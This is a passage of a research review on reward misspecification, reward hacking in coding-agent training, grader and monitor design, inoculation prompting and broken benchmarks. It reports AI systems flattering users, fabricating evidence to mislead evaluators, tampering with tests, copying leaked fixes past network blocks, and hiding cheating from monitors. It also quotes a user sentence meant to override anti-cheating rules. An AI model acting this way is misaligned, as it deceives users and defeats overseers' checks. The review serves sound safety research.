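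This is encouraging, but the assistant knew in advance that the goal was a house and exactly how to score any plan, so it only had to work out which house. For most requests to a language model, nobody can specify the set of possible goals that precisely. Assistance games also need an accurate model of how people act, and Laidlaw and colleagues warn that an assistant that misunderstands how people communicate could perform poorly with real users.

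### Learning a reward from comparisons

Developers of language models usually learn the objective from comparisons, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the standard assumption is that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

If A scores 1 point higher than B, people should prefer A 73 percent of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. As in inverse reward design, people's choices are noisy evidence of what they value. But the usual method keeps a single best estimate of the reward and discards the uncertainty. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, a 2024 talk, Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind gives an example involving emojis. Raters may like a few emojis in an answer, so the reward model learns that emojis are good,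 and the policy puts them everywhere. The comparisons never included an answer full of emojis, so the reward model should have been uncertain about such an answer.

Learning from comparisons means designers don't have to write a formula, but the raters' judgment determines the objective. Suppose a correct but unwelcome answer has a true quality of 2, a flattering but mistaken one has a true quality of 1.5, and raters unconsciously add 1 point for flattery. With unlimited data, the reward model scores the answers 2 and 2.5. It accurately predicts that raters will prefer the flattering answer 62 percent of the time. More comparisons would measure the raters' bias more precisely but wouldn't remove it.

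Real comparisons contain such a bias. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an analysis of Anthropic's preference data by Sharma and colleagues, in which raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Optimizing against reward models sometimes made answers more agreeable but less truthful. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an extreme example from the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. The model replied "That's incredibly powerful" to a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet.

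Raters also can't penalize what they don't see. In one of Dragan's examples, a user asks for a table at a fully booked restaurant, and the model hacks the booking system to replace someone else's name with the user's. The user sees only the reservation and gives a thumbs up.

### When approval rises and correctness doesn't

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this kind of training makes errors harder for people to catch. They used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for it. In the other, it wrote a program.

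For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from different models. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest unit tests, to imitate the evaluators, who in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program judged the models' outputs from before and after training, on 250 questions for each task. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgments.

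| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

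Correctness barely improved in any of the three. In the second row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The last column covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it solved doesn't explain the result.

Before training, models often contradicted themselves when defending a wrong answer. Afterwards, their arguments were more consistent and their made-up evidence more convincing. Their programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which wrong programs now often passed. The evaluators spent as much time as before on the questions and slightly more on the programs, so they hadn't become careless. When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness itself, correctness did improve, and the model misled people far less often when it was wrong.

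However, the question-answering experiments have a serious flaw. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's assessment, about 86 to 88 percent of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to determine the answer, so the policy had little chance of learning to answer correctly. The reward models weren't given the passage at all, so they couldn't identify correct answers, and training could reward little besides answers that sounded right.

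Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model but gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage. They also used a newer language model and prompted it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas it had stayed at around 50 in the original setup. When they cut the passage again but kept their other changes, accuracy remained close to chance, so most of the improvement seems to depend on the text that had been cut.

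They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming models. Shortened prompts affected roughly a third of the programming problems, but in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of their critique, they say they would be somewhat surprised if such issues explained most of that result. That version also includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who say that shortening is common in training software and that they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people with no time to check a long text.

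The experiment is still informative because people often have to judge answers they can't check. It shows that training can increase approval without increasing correctness when the reward can't detect correctness. It provides little evidence about how often this happens when the reward model has the information it needs. The programming result is the stronger of the two.

### Wrong models of people

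Full passages remove one source of error, but another is the assumed relationship between what people do and what they value. This assumption matters most for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from people's behavior. In a post on the method, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café and finds it closed. An algorithm that assumes the person knew the opening hours would infer that they wanted a walk rather than a drink.

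In a more detailed example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious paper and leaves it until the last day. Submitting earlier is slightly better, so a perfectly rational person would write the paper on the first day or not at all. Steinhardt and Evans ran two models on her behavior. After six days of delay, a model that assumed rational choices with some random noise assigned a very high probability to Alice not caring about the paper. A model that allowed for procrastination never assigned this a high probability.

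A model of what a person wants can be wrong and still predict their behavior very accurately. If someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100, a model in which they enjoy boring work will be right 99 percent of the time. A model with the correct goal but a few small mistakes about the plan could score lower, in which case choosing the more accurate model would mean choosing the wrong account of what the person wants.

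More data of the same kind doesn't necessarily help. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* illustrates this with a straight line fitted to part of a curve. Extra points from that part determine the same line more precisely, but it will still be wrong elsewhere. Steinhardt recommends judging inferred values by whether they predict behavior in a wide range of situations, including ones where someone has intervened to change the circumstances. It is less clear how to train a model this way, since most of those situations never occur.

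The formula for comparisons also assumes a simple kind of noisy rationality. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that the most common models of behavior, including this one, are much simpler than the true relationship between preferences and actions. Dragan expects keeping the reward uncertain to help with accidental correlations, such as the one with emojis, but not with feedback biased in a consistent direction.

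### Asking a model what people want

Dragan used to worry about a robot that, when told to clean a room, destroys a carefully built house of cards because it can't predict that anyone would mind. A language model can now infer that the owner probably wants to keep it. Dragan argues that this inference gives no protection if it isn't part of the optimization target. For example, a coding model that is rewarded whenever someone deploys its changes may learn to get as many deployed as possible, including ones with subtle faults, even though it could predict that nobody wants this.

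Dragan thinks a model like this is in one respect more dangerous than an ignorant one. An ignorant model would pursue the wrong goal openly, so people could correct it, whereas a model that can predict their objections may do better on its target by hiding what it does. METR's experiment with o3 fits the first part of this argument, that a model can predict objections, since o3 could tell that its gaming went against the user's intention.

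The obvious remedy is to prompt the model for what people want and use its output as the reward. Dragan called this promising in 2024 but found the answers too unstable. One question was whether to make people merely think they were happy if improving their lives was too costly. The model's output was "no" when the prompt called for a yes or no followed by an explanation, but "yes" when it called for only a yes or no.

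Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mostly indirect. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* cites two 2025 studies suggesting that the instability persisted. In one, models endorsed either side of a moral conflict, depending on whose perspective the prompt presented. In the other, they complied with illogical medical requests up to 100 percent of the time. A reward based on such answers could depend more on the wording of the question than on what people want.

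Models do better when they judge a specific piece of work against written instructions. But the Claude models Zhong and colleagues used as detectors missed many more violations on larger software tasks than on short programming problems. Such tests probably overstate how well the judgments would work as a reward, because the models that produced the work hadn't trained against the judge. A policy trained against the judge would earn more reward from any violation the judge missed, and so would learn to produce more of them.

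A model can also translate people's intentions into a reward function. *RDA* (2026) defines the task as finding, for an instruction such as a text or video, the reward function whose trained policy scores highest at following it. The definition leaves open where that score comes from, and so how to judge whether the behavior is what the person meant. This matters because a policy can score high and still behave unnaturally, as the humanoid policies in the previous section did.

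A direct test would train a policy on a model's judgments of what users intended, then check the results against a gold measure as training continued. None of these studies does that. Developers already train with models that grade answers against a written rubric, but people or models still have to write the rubric. For now, it seems safer to treat a model's answer as one more piece of evidence about the goal. A team could ask the same question in several wordings and refer the case to a person whenever the answers conflict. This wouldn't catch a bias that affects every wording the same way.

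## Training language models on graders that can be cheated

When developers train a language model with reinforcement learning, an automatic grader often scores its answers by running tests, applying a rubric or asking another model. If the model exploits a loophole in the grader, it earns reward, and training makes it more likely to cheat again. Developers can strengthen the grader, and they can limit what the model learns from the cheating that still gets through. The second approach matters because they are unlikely to find every loophole.

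### Blocking one shortcut

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a persistent loophole in training a coding agent. The agent had to fix real bugs in GitHub projects. The fixes were already public, so the agent could earn the reward by finding one and copying it.

The team had removed the obvious traces of later fixes from its copies of the projects. As training went on, the agent tried to reconnect the projects to GitHub or download their histories with standard tools. Cutting off network access would have stopped this, but the team kept it because it decided that agents need it to install software and read documentation. The team blocked any command that contained both a link to a code repository and a word such as "git", "curl" or "wget", and told the agent the action was prohibited.

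When the team trained the agent without this block, it learned to retrieve the fixes as it became more capable. With the block in place, the average run grew from 50 to 130 turns, which the team interprets as a new ability to work on long tasks. After reading some of the runs, the team concluded that the block had effectively eliminated reward hacking.

That conclusion depends on the readers recognizing every cheat, and a rule that looks for particular words is easy to avoid. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), for example, reports agents that got the source code by installing the project as an ordinary Python package, which doesn't require a link to a repository. Its developers hid the project history and allowed connections only to approved services. For Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the developers also cut off network access to the fixes and ran a "hack agent" to look for remaining leaks. They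 closed the leaks it found and ran it again. Using a hack agent seems like a good precaution, since it can find a loophole before the model being trained does.

### Three qualities of a grader

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that reliably checking a coding agent's work has become harder than producing it. The paper judges graders by three qualities. A grader is scalable if it uses few enough resources to run throughout training, faithful if its scores reflect what the user really wants, and robust if its scores remain accurate on unusual outputs and when a stronger model tries to exploit the grader. According to the paper, most existing graders have only two of these qualities.

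| Grader | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Yes | No, they check only a small part of what users want | Fairly |
| A language model as judge | Yes | Yes | No, a stronger model can exploit it |
| Expert review | No | Yes | Yes |

The team then tries four ways of building a better grader, each for a different kind of task.

### Tests with a monitor

For bug-fixing tasks, the Qwen Team starts with changes that GitHub projects have already accepted and separates each fix from its tests. The tests have to fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code, but this doesn't guarantee that they match the written task. Some instructions refer to private discussions that the agent can't read, and some tests pass only if the code repeats a typo from the original fix.

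The team removed such tasks by having an agent explore each project and judge whether the instructions were clear and matched the tests. Reinforcement learning on the remaining tasks gave better results on two of three benchmarks and similar results on the third. The filter also showed that tasks that one of the team's models always failed were unusually likely to be faulty, so a zero success rate doesn't necessarily mean a task is hard.

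Even good tests can't show whether the agent wrote a fix or copied it, so the team checked which shortcuts were associated with success. Overall, 60 percent of runs passed. Runs that tampered with the testing software passed only 41 percent of the time, probably because the team had already made tampering difficult. Runs that retrieved a copy of the solution passed 72 percent of the time. Only about 4 percent of all runs did this, but training is likely to make it more common because those runs passed more often.

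The team added a monitor that checks the agent's commands, network access and edits for known shortcuts, and penalizes the parts of a run that match. Another agent regularly reviews recent runs and updates the monitor with new shortcuts that recur. Monitoring actions is sensible because, as MIRI warns, penalizing what a monitor sees in a model's reasoning can teach the model to hide its cheating.

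The table shows average results on three benchmarks of software bugs.

| Outcome | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with no detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The last row, the sum of the other two, is what a team would see if it looked only at the tests. By that measure the monitor made the model worse, even though the share of apparently honest solutions rose by half. A team should therefore expect the test score to fall when it closes a loophole, and shouldn't take the fall as evidence that the fix failed.

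However, the same monitor that penalized shortcuts during training also determined which solutions counted as honest. A model that learned to use shortcuts the monitor misses would produce the same improvement in the table. A stronger test would use a second detector that played no part in training, or have people read a sample of the runs that passed.

### Rubrics, users and an automated agent

A web page can pass every test and still look terrible, so for web design the Qwen Team had a judge model score screenshots and code against a rubric, which averaged about 26 items per task. Ranking eight models by these scores gave an order close to that from human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.91. But in individual comparisons the judge agreed with people only 34 to 41 percent of the time, though ties may partly explain the low figure. This matters because reinforcement learning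 rewards individual outputs, and a judge that ranks models well on average can still often misjudge particular pages.

The rubric also had a loophole. Models trained against judges that looked only at code and still images wrote longer and longer code, which raised their scores. The team then built an interactive judge that plans clicks and other actions, carries them out in a real browser, and scores a recording of what happened. Training against this judge gave higher test scores without making the code longer. In a separate experiment, the team used the judge to select training examples, and the model's score on an internal human evaluation rose from 78 to 84.

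For everyday programming help, the team treated users as the graders. It collected 125,528 records of engineers at the company working with a coding assistant, and had a language model label the engineers' replies. Excluding the opening requests, 20 percent of replies were negative and only 3.5 percent were positive, since people usually move on when something works. Leaving out the work that users had rejected made training less effective. Keeping all the records, but training the model to make rejected work less likely and approved work more likely, worked better. This method scored 59.8 percent on one public benchmark, compared with 54.2 percent for ordinary training on the same records, and 28.1 percent on an internal benchmark, compared with 14.8 percent.

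The team calls users the most faithful graders and says they are relatively robust. The GPT-4o update gives reason to doubt their robustness, because it was trained on users' ratings and became sycophantic. The engineers' replies came from past conversations, so the team's model couldn't try out ways to please them during training. The team hopes to keep collecting reactions to each new model and training on them, which would weaken that protection.

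The fourth type of grader is an automated agent for large programs written from scratch, which could each take hundreds of tests to check fully. The agent turns the specification into a checklist, inspects and runs the program, and gives it an overall score. Early versions often read the code without running it. Some fixed the program's bugs before grading it, or argued that a failed test didn't matter. The team checked the agent on 104 tasks that already had tests, with up to four programs for each. At first, the agent picked the program with the best test results on 57.9 percent of the tasks. Better instructions raised this to 67.4 percent, but adding still more rules reduced it to 59.6 percent.

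This grader had the smallest measured effect. The team used it to select 9,139 training examples, and a model trained on them scored 23.5 on a test of coding ability, compared with 21.6 for a model trained on the same number of random examples. A model trained for longer on all 19,050 available examples scored 24.8. The team used the grader only to select data, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would work as a reward that a model could learn to exploit.

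### Does every grader eventually fail?

The Qwen Team concludes from these results that no fixed reward function can remain effective as a model improves, so the grader must improve too. The team's experience with coding agents supports this. Even after the team removed later fixes from the project histories and restricted network access, a newer model found copies of solutions in some runs. When the team trained without the monitor, the pass rate could stay high while the share of solutions reached without cheating fell sharply late in training.

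But the evidence doesn't support the claim as a general law. The team calls reward hacking inevitable and cites Skalse and colleagues, whose theorem shows that nearly every proxy can be hacked in principle, but not that training will find the hack. The team also didn't compare a fixed monitor with an updated one. For a task with an exact and complete check, such as winning a game of chess, a fixed reward may work indefinitely. The claim is most convincing for tasks like writing software, where people can't write down everything they want and the agent has many ways to affect its own test.

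After a team updates the grader, its scores can no longer be compared with earlier ones. The team can deal with this problem by saving some old outputs and rescoring them with each new version.

### When cheating spreads to other behavior

Anthropic's study of November 2025, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, suggests that the harm from a loophole can spread beyond a bad solution to the task in question, which makes even a few loopholes harder to tolerate. The study looked at models that learned to reward hack in reinforcement learning of the kind Anthropic uses in production. According to MIRI's summary, learning to cheat drastically increased other unwanted behavior, including deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behavior from casual chats, but not from more complex tasks.

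This resembles emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior behaves badly in general. In one example, researchers trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user, and it then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. One interpretation is that the model learns what kind of assistant would write such code, as well as how to write it. Cheating on a test could have the same effect if the model learns to act like an assistant that cheats.

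Anthropic had more success with inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the shortcut is allowed. If a model edits the tests against instructions and earns the reward, training reinforces disobedience along with the edit. If the prompt permits the edit, a well-behaved assistant might make it too, so the model can learn the shortcut without also learning that it is the kind of assistant that breaks rules. Developers can leave the permission out when they release the model.

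If this explanation is right, forbidding the shortcut during training could make matters worse whenever the prohibition fails. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), prohibitions delayed and reduced reward hacking in all four models tested but did not prevent it. But that study doesn't compare the side effects of forbidding and allowing the shortcut, and MIRI notes that nobody understands well why inoculation prompting works.

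Inoculation also doesn't repair the grader. When cheating earns the reward, training puts less pressure on the model to learn the intended skill, and permission to cheat may make it cheat more during training. Anthropic's researchers recommend the method as one of several defenses. One advantage is that developers can see where the loopholes are when the model cheats openly.

### Gaps in inoculation

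Inoculation prompts can also hide the spread of bad behavior instead of preventing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on insecure code, obvious lies and answers in the persona of Hitler, together with an inoculation prompt. The models behaved well on the usual tests without the prompt, but restoring it made them behave badly in ways the training examples hadn't included. Harmless prompts of a similar form and prompts with the opposite meaning could have the same effect.

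The effect was generally weaker, but still present, when the training examples came from the model itself or included reasoning. Anthropic's production training probably has both features, so its models may be less affected than most of the models tested. Dubiński and colleagues tested only fine-tuning on examples, not reinforcement learning.

A later variant has the same weakness. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the training prompts contained an invented word for a kind of quarantine. The finished model gave misaligned answers 21 percent of the time with an ordinary prompt. This rose to 51 percent when the prompt mentioned quarantine in plain English, 38 percent when it mentioned a sandbox, and 43 percent when it mentioned a simulation. Users might easily write such words when they ask a model to test software.

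Two other obvious remedies were also incomplete. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 percent of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. But when it had to format its answers as Python code, a model trained on a mix with only 20 percent insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3 percent of the time. Fine-tuning on up to 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code didn't fully solve the problem either.

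This also matters for teams that strengthen their graders. Even with a good monitor, a small amount of cheating succeeds among a large amount of honest work, which is a similar mixture. It is uncertain whether reinforcement learning on that mixture has the same effect, but a clean result on standard questions wouldn't rule the effect out.

A team that uses inoculation should therefore test the finished model both with and without cues from its training. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests each model with no system prompt, the training prompt, reworded versions of that prompt, general-purpose prompts, and prompts that hint at a persona. For a coding model, it would make sense to add tasks that resemble those where cheating was rewarded.

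A related method, recontextualization, also changes the prompts a model sees in training, and aims to reduce specification gaming without changing the specification. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues group it with inoculation prompting as a way to shape how a model generalizes. Both could help a team that knows its grader is flawed but can't yet fix it. It seems wise to test recontextualization for the same hidden effects, since it also works through training prompts.

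### What raises or lowers gaming in finished models

Training can make models more likely to game tasks they have never seen. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested this in eight settings, five of which did not involve coding. In one of those five, a model plays a sales agent that can meet its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, it handles customer service and can avoid bad ratings by withholding the rating page link from angry customers.

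One study compared four pairs of open models, in which the second model was the first with additional reinforcement learning for reasoning. This training raised the rate of gaming in every pair, by 32 to 170 percent. On average, the rate rose by 43 percent in settings without coding and by 301 percent in settings with it, to about four times the original rate. Coding tasks were common in training, so the models may have learned similar exploits there.

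Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, since some of the original models struggled with the more complicated settings and never got far enough to cheat. The researchers also couldn't distinguish exploits that training had rewarded from a general habit of reasoning about how to score well, because they couldn't see the training records of the leading commercial models.

Increasing a model's reasoning effort had a weaker effect. All six models in this test gamed more with high reasoning effort than with low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model also had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced gaming. The two Claude models gamed as much or more with no reasoning, so turning reasoning off wouldn't reliably reduce gaming.

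Two changes to the instructions helped. One let the model opt out of an impossible task, for example by skipping it. In a data-entry setting with a missing task, this cut the rate of made-up answers to 7 percent for Grok and below 3 percent for every other model. It worked less well for coding, and for models outside the OpenAI and xAI families it made little difference overall or slightly increased gaming.

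The other change was an instruction not to use the specific exploit. This lowered the rate for every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose rate was already low. It nearly eliminated invalid sales but had much less effect on coding. Naming the exploit may work better than general requests like METR's. But a team can only name exploits it knows about, so Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues expect weaker results in real use.

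### Written principles and steering

Instructions can also state general principles against cheating, and a team with access to a model's internals can try to change its behavior directly. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, October 2026) compared these two approaches on Qwen3.5-27B, an open model. It measured cheating on impossible programming tasks and used the original versions of those tasks to check whether the model could still program.

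As a language model works, it represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Steering changes these numbers along a chosen direction v. If h is the list and p measures how far h extends along v, the two main methods are

addition: new h = h + s × v

capping: new h = h − max(0, p − limit) × v.

Addition changes every step of the model's reasoning by the same amount s, while capping changes p only when it is above the limit. With a limit of 2, for example, capping reduces 5 to 2 and leaves 1 unchanged.

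The researchers found directions in several ways. The simplest method took the difference between the model's average activations when it planned to cheat and when it declined to. Another method trained a direction to make the model less likely to write sentences in which it decides to cheat and more likely to write ones such as "I should not hack the tests." The table shows the results for written principles and for one setting of each of these directions.

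| Method | Cheated on impossible tasks | Submitted an honest attempt | Solved the original tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Written principles in the prompt | 2% | 78% | 77% |
| Capping, with the difference direction | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Addition, with the trained direction | 0% | 92% | 82% |

Each figure comes from only 60 runs, two on each of 30 tasks. The model cheated once with the written principles and never with the best steering, which is no evidence that steering is better at preventing cheating. The rise in solved tasks from 75 to 82 percent is probably luck too, since slightly weaker and stronger steering gave 77 and 72 percent. Steering has a clearer advantage in honest attempts, though the trained direction had explicitly encouraged the model to submit them.

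Written principles are much easier to use, but they proved fragile. When the researchers added a sentence to the user's message saying that the only goal was to pass the tests and that conflicting rules didn't apply, most of the improvement disappeared. They argue that steering would be more robust because a user can't tell the model to ignore it. That is plausible, but they didn't test steering with the same sentence.

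Steering also reduced cheating on questions unrelated to programming. On 309 new prompts, the model cheated 42 percent of the time without steering. A steering direction trained on the original coding runs reduced this to 6 percent at its strongest setting, but the share of garbled or otherwise unusable answers rose from 4 to 11 percent. At a weaker setting, the model cheated 12 percent of the time and 6 percent of its answers were unusable. Meek and colleagues had to choose new steering strengths for these prompts using a separate set of examples, so a team would probably have to do the same for each new kind of task.

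## Correcting, retiring and reporting on a flawed benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers keep the methods that raise the score and drop the ones that don't, so a popular benchmark becomes the objective of a whole research field, even if nobody trains on it directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) compares this to repeatedly reusing the same validation set. Over time, the field is left with methods that suit that particular benchmark.

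A flawed benchmark is harder to repair than a private reward function because other people have already published results on it. The maintainers can correct the tasks and release a new version, or users can stop relying on the benchmark. If it is unclear how to score certain runs, an evaluator can report the result under each scoring rule. Prominent examples of all three appeared in 2026.

### Correcting FrontierMath

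FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress. A program checks each answer. The hardest problems, in Tier 4, can take a specialist several days.

Other mathematicians reviewed every problem before it went into the benchmark. Epoch AI also had a random sample reviewed a second time, and about 1 in 20 of those problems needed correcting. But in May 2026, Epoch AI warned on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and promised new scores after human review. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the final figure at 42 percent. In version 2, released on June 12, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

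The second reviewers were also experts, but solving a problem independently can take days, and a quicker review may only show that the problem looks right. A low error rate from spot checks is therefore weak evidence that a very hard benchmark is sound.

Epoch was auditing its own work, so it had a reason to find few errors, which makes the 42 percent more believable. But it had a financial tie to a company whose models it tests. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems and has the solutions to all but 50 of them. Epoch withheld 20 Tier 4 problems from OpenAI, which allows a rough check of whether access helped its models. In Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, which used version 1, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems OpenAI could see and 10 of the 20 it couldn't. The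 numbers are small, but they give no sign of an advantage.

Epoch kept version 1 available and published new scores on version 2. According to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consulting agency Digital Applied, Epoch found that all scores rose while the ranking of models stayed similar. GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4 rose from about 35 percent to 72.5 percent, and the agency attributes most of this increase to the corrections.

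The corrections probably weren't the only cause of the rise. Epoch scores models on the private problems, and Tier 4 had 48 of these in version 1 and has 41 in version 2. GPT-5.5's score of 35 percent on version 1 is 17 problems. Epoch corrected 12 Tier 4 problems. If GPT-5.5 had failed all 12 because of the errors, then solved them all after the correction along with the same 17 as before, it would have scored 29 out of 41, or 71 percent. So the corrections could explain nearly all of the rise only if every one of them helped the model. Different settings or luck in the later run probably contributed too. Digital Applied cautions that the two scores come from different times and have wide margins of error.

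As with an updated grader, rescoring saved answers would measure the effect of a correction more directly, but only for problems where the answer key alone was wrong. If the wording of a problem changed, researchers have to run the models on it again.

### Withdrawing support for SWE-bench

SWE-bench, released in 2023, accepts a model's fix for a real software bug if the fix passes hidden tests. Many of the tests were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 tasks, three to a task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026, progress on this version had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark.

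OpenAI picked the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked any fault they found. The reviewers judged 82 tasks (59.4 percent) to be seriously flawed. In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One test, for example, imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the task description, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In 26 others, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

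The second fault was contamination, meaning that models had seen the tasks or their solutions in training. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model recalled in its reasoning the software release that had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each task. For some tasks, all three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description.

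Better tests would have fixed the first fault but not the second, because the solutions were already in the models' training data. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, asked other developers to do the same, and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It did not recalculate earlier scores, so they remain unchanged in old announcements.

OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified and sells models that compete on it. It audited tasks that a model often failed, which was likely to reveal tests that reject correct answers but unlikely to reveal tests that accept wrong ones. The audit of the tests could therefore show only that scores were too low. The evidence of contamination suggests that scores were too high, both for OpenAI's own model and for its competitors'.

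The recommendation of SWE-bench Pro lasted about five months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, reports an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, their tests and models' attempts at them. Coding agents then ran each flagged task's tests and inspected the project, and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark is broken. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks as closely, so some of those may be broken too.

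OpenAI retracted its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro and advised developers to examine their results carefully, but again did not restate any scores. It uses such scores in its own safety and release decisions, so it has a reason to want them to be accurate. In February it had preferred SWE-bench Pro because the benchmark showed fewer signs of contamination, but it had reported no audit of the tests. A replacement benchmark needs the same checks as the one it replaces before anyone recommends it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports a different problem. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

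### What a score on a partly broken test can mean

The best score on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3 percent, or 587 of 731 tasks. If about 30 percent of the tasks are broken, there are about 219 broken tasks and 512 sound ones. The model could then have solved anywhere from about 368 of the sound tasks (72 percent) to all of them, and the overall score doesn't show where in that range it falls.

The model failed 144 tasks. If all 144 were broken, it passed every sound task. If all 144 were sound, it passed 512 − 144 = 368 of the sound tasks, or 72 percent. The true figure could be anywhere between 72 and 100 percent. In general, if the model passed k of the broken tasks, then

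pass rate on sound tasks = (587 − k) ÷ 512.

If it passed half of the broken tasks, for example, it passed about 93 percent of the sound ones. The limits hardly change if we use either review's count instead of the 30 percent estimate.

| Broken tasks | Sound tasks | Lowest possible rate on sound tasks | Highest possible rate | Broken tasks the model must have passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (agents and researcher) | 531 | 73% | 100% | At least 56 |
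| 219 (30 percent) | 512 | 72% | 100% | At least 75 |
| 249 (engineers) | 482 | 70% | 100% | At least 105 |

The simplest way to narrow the range is to get the list of broken tasks and the model's result on each task, which together give the exact rate on sound tasks. Without those, it helps to know how each task is broken. Tests that are too strict tend to fail correct fixes, so if most of the faults are of this kind, the rate is probably near the top of the range. Tests that check too little tend to pass incomplete fixes, so if most of the faults are of that kind, the rate is probably nearer the bottom.

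OpenAI gives some of this information. The engineers considered weak tests the main problem in 9.4 percent of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, while the agents' review found this in 4.1 percent, or about 30. Both numbers are smaller than the corresponding minimums in the table's last column. By the engineers' count, the model passed at least 105 broken tasks, and at least 36 of those had some other main fault, such as a missing requirement. Perhaps the model guessed what the tests checked for, or it remembered or copied the original fix, or some of the faults were less serious than the engineers thought. Someone would have to read the runs to tell these explanations apart.

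The same calculation can show whether an improvement is too large for the broken tasks to explain. Eight months earlier, the best score was 23.3 percent, or 170 tasks. Even if all 170 were sound, the rate on sound tasks was only 33 percent, so it has since risen by at least 39 percentage points. Copied or remembered solutions could still account for part of the rise. A difference of two or three points between current models, however, could easily reverse on the sound tasks.

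### Reporting several values for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

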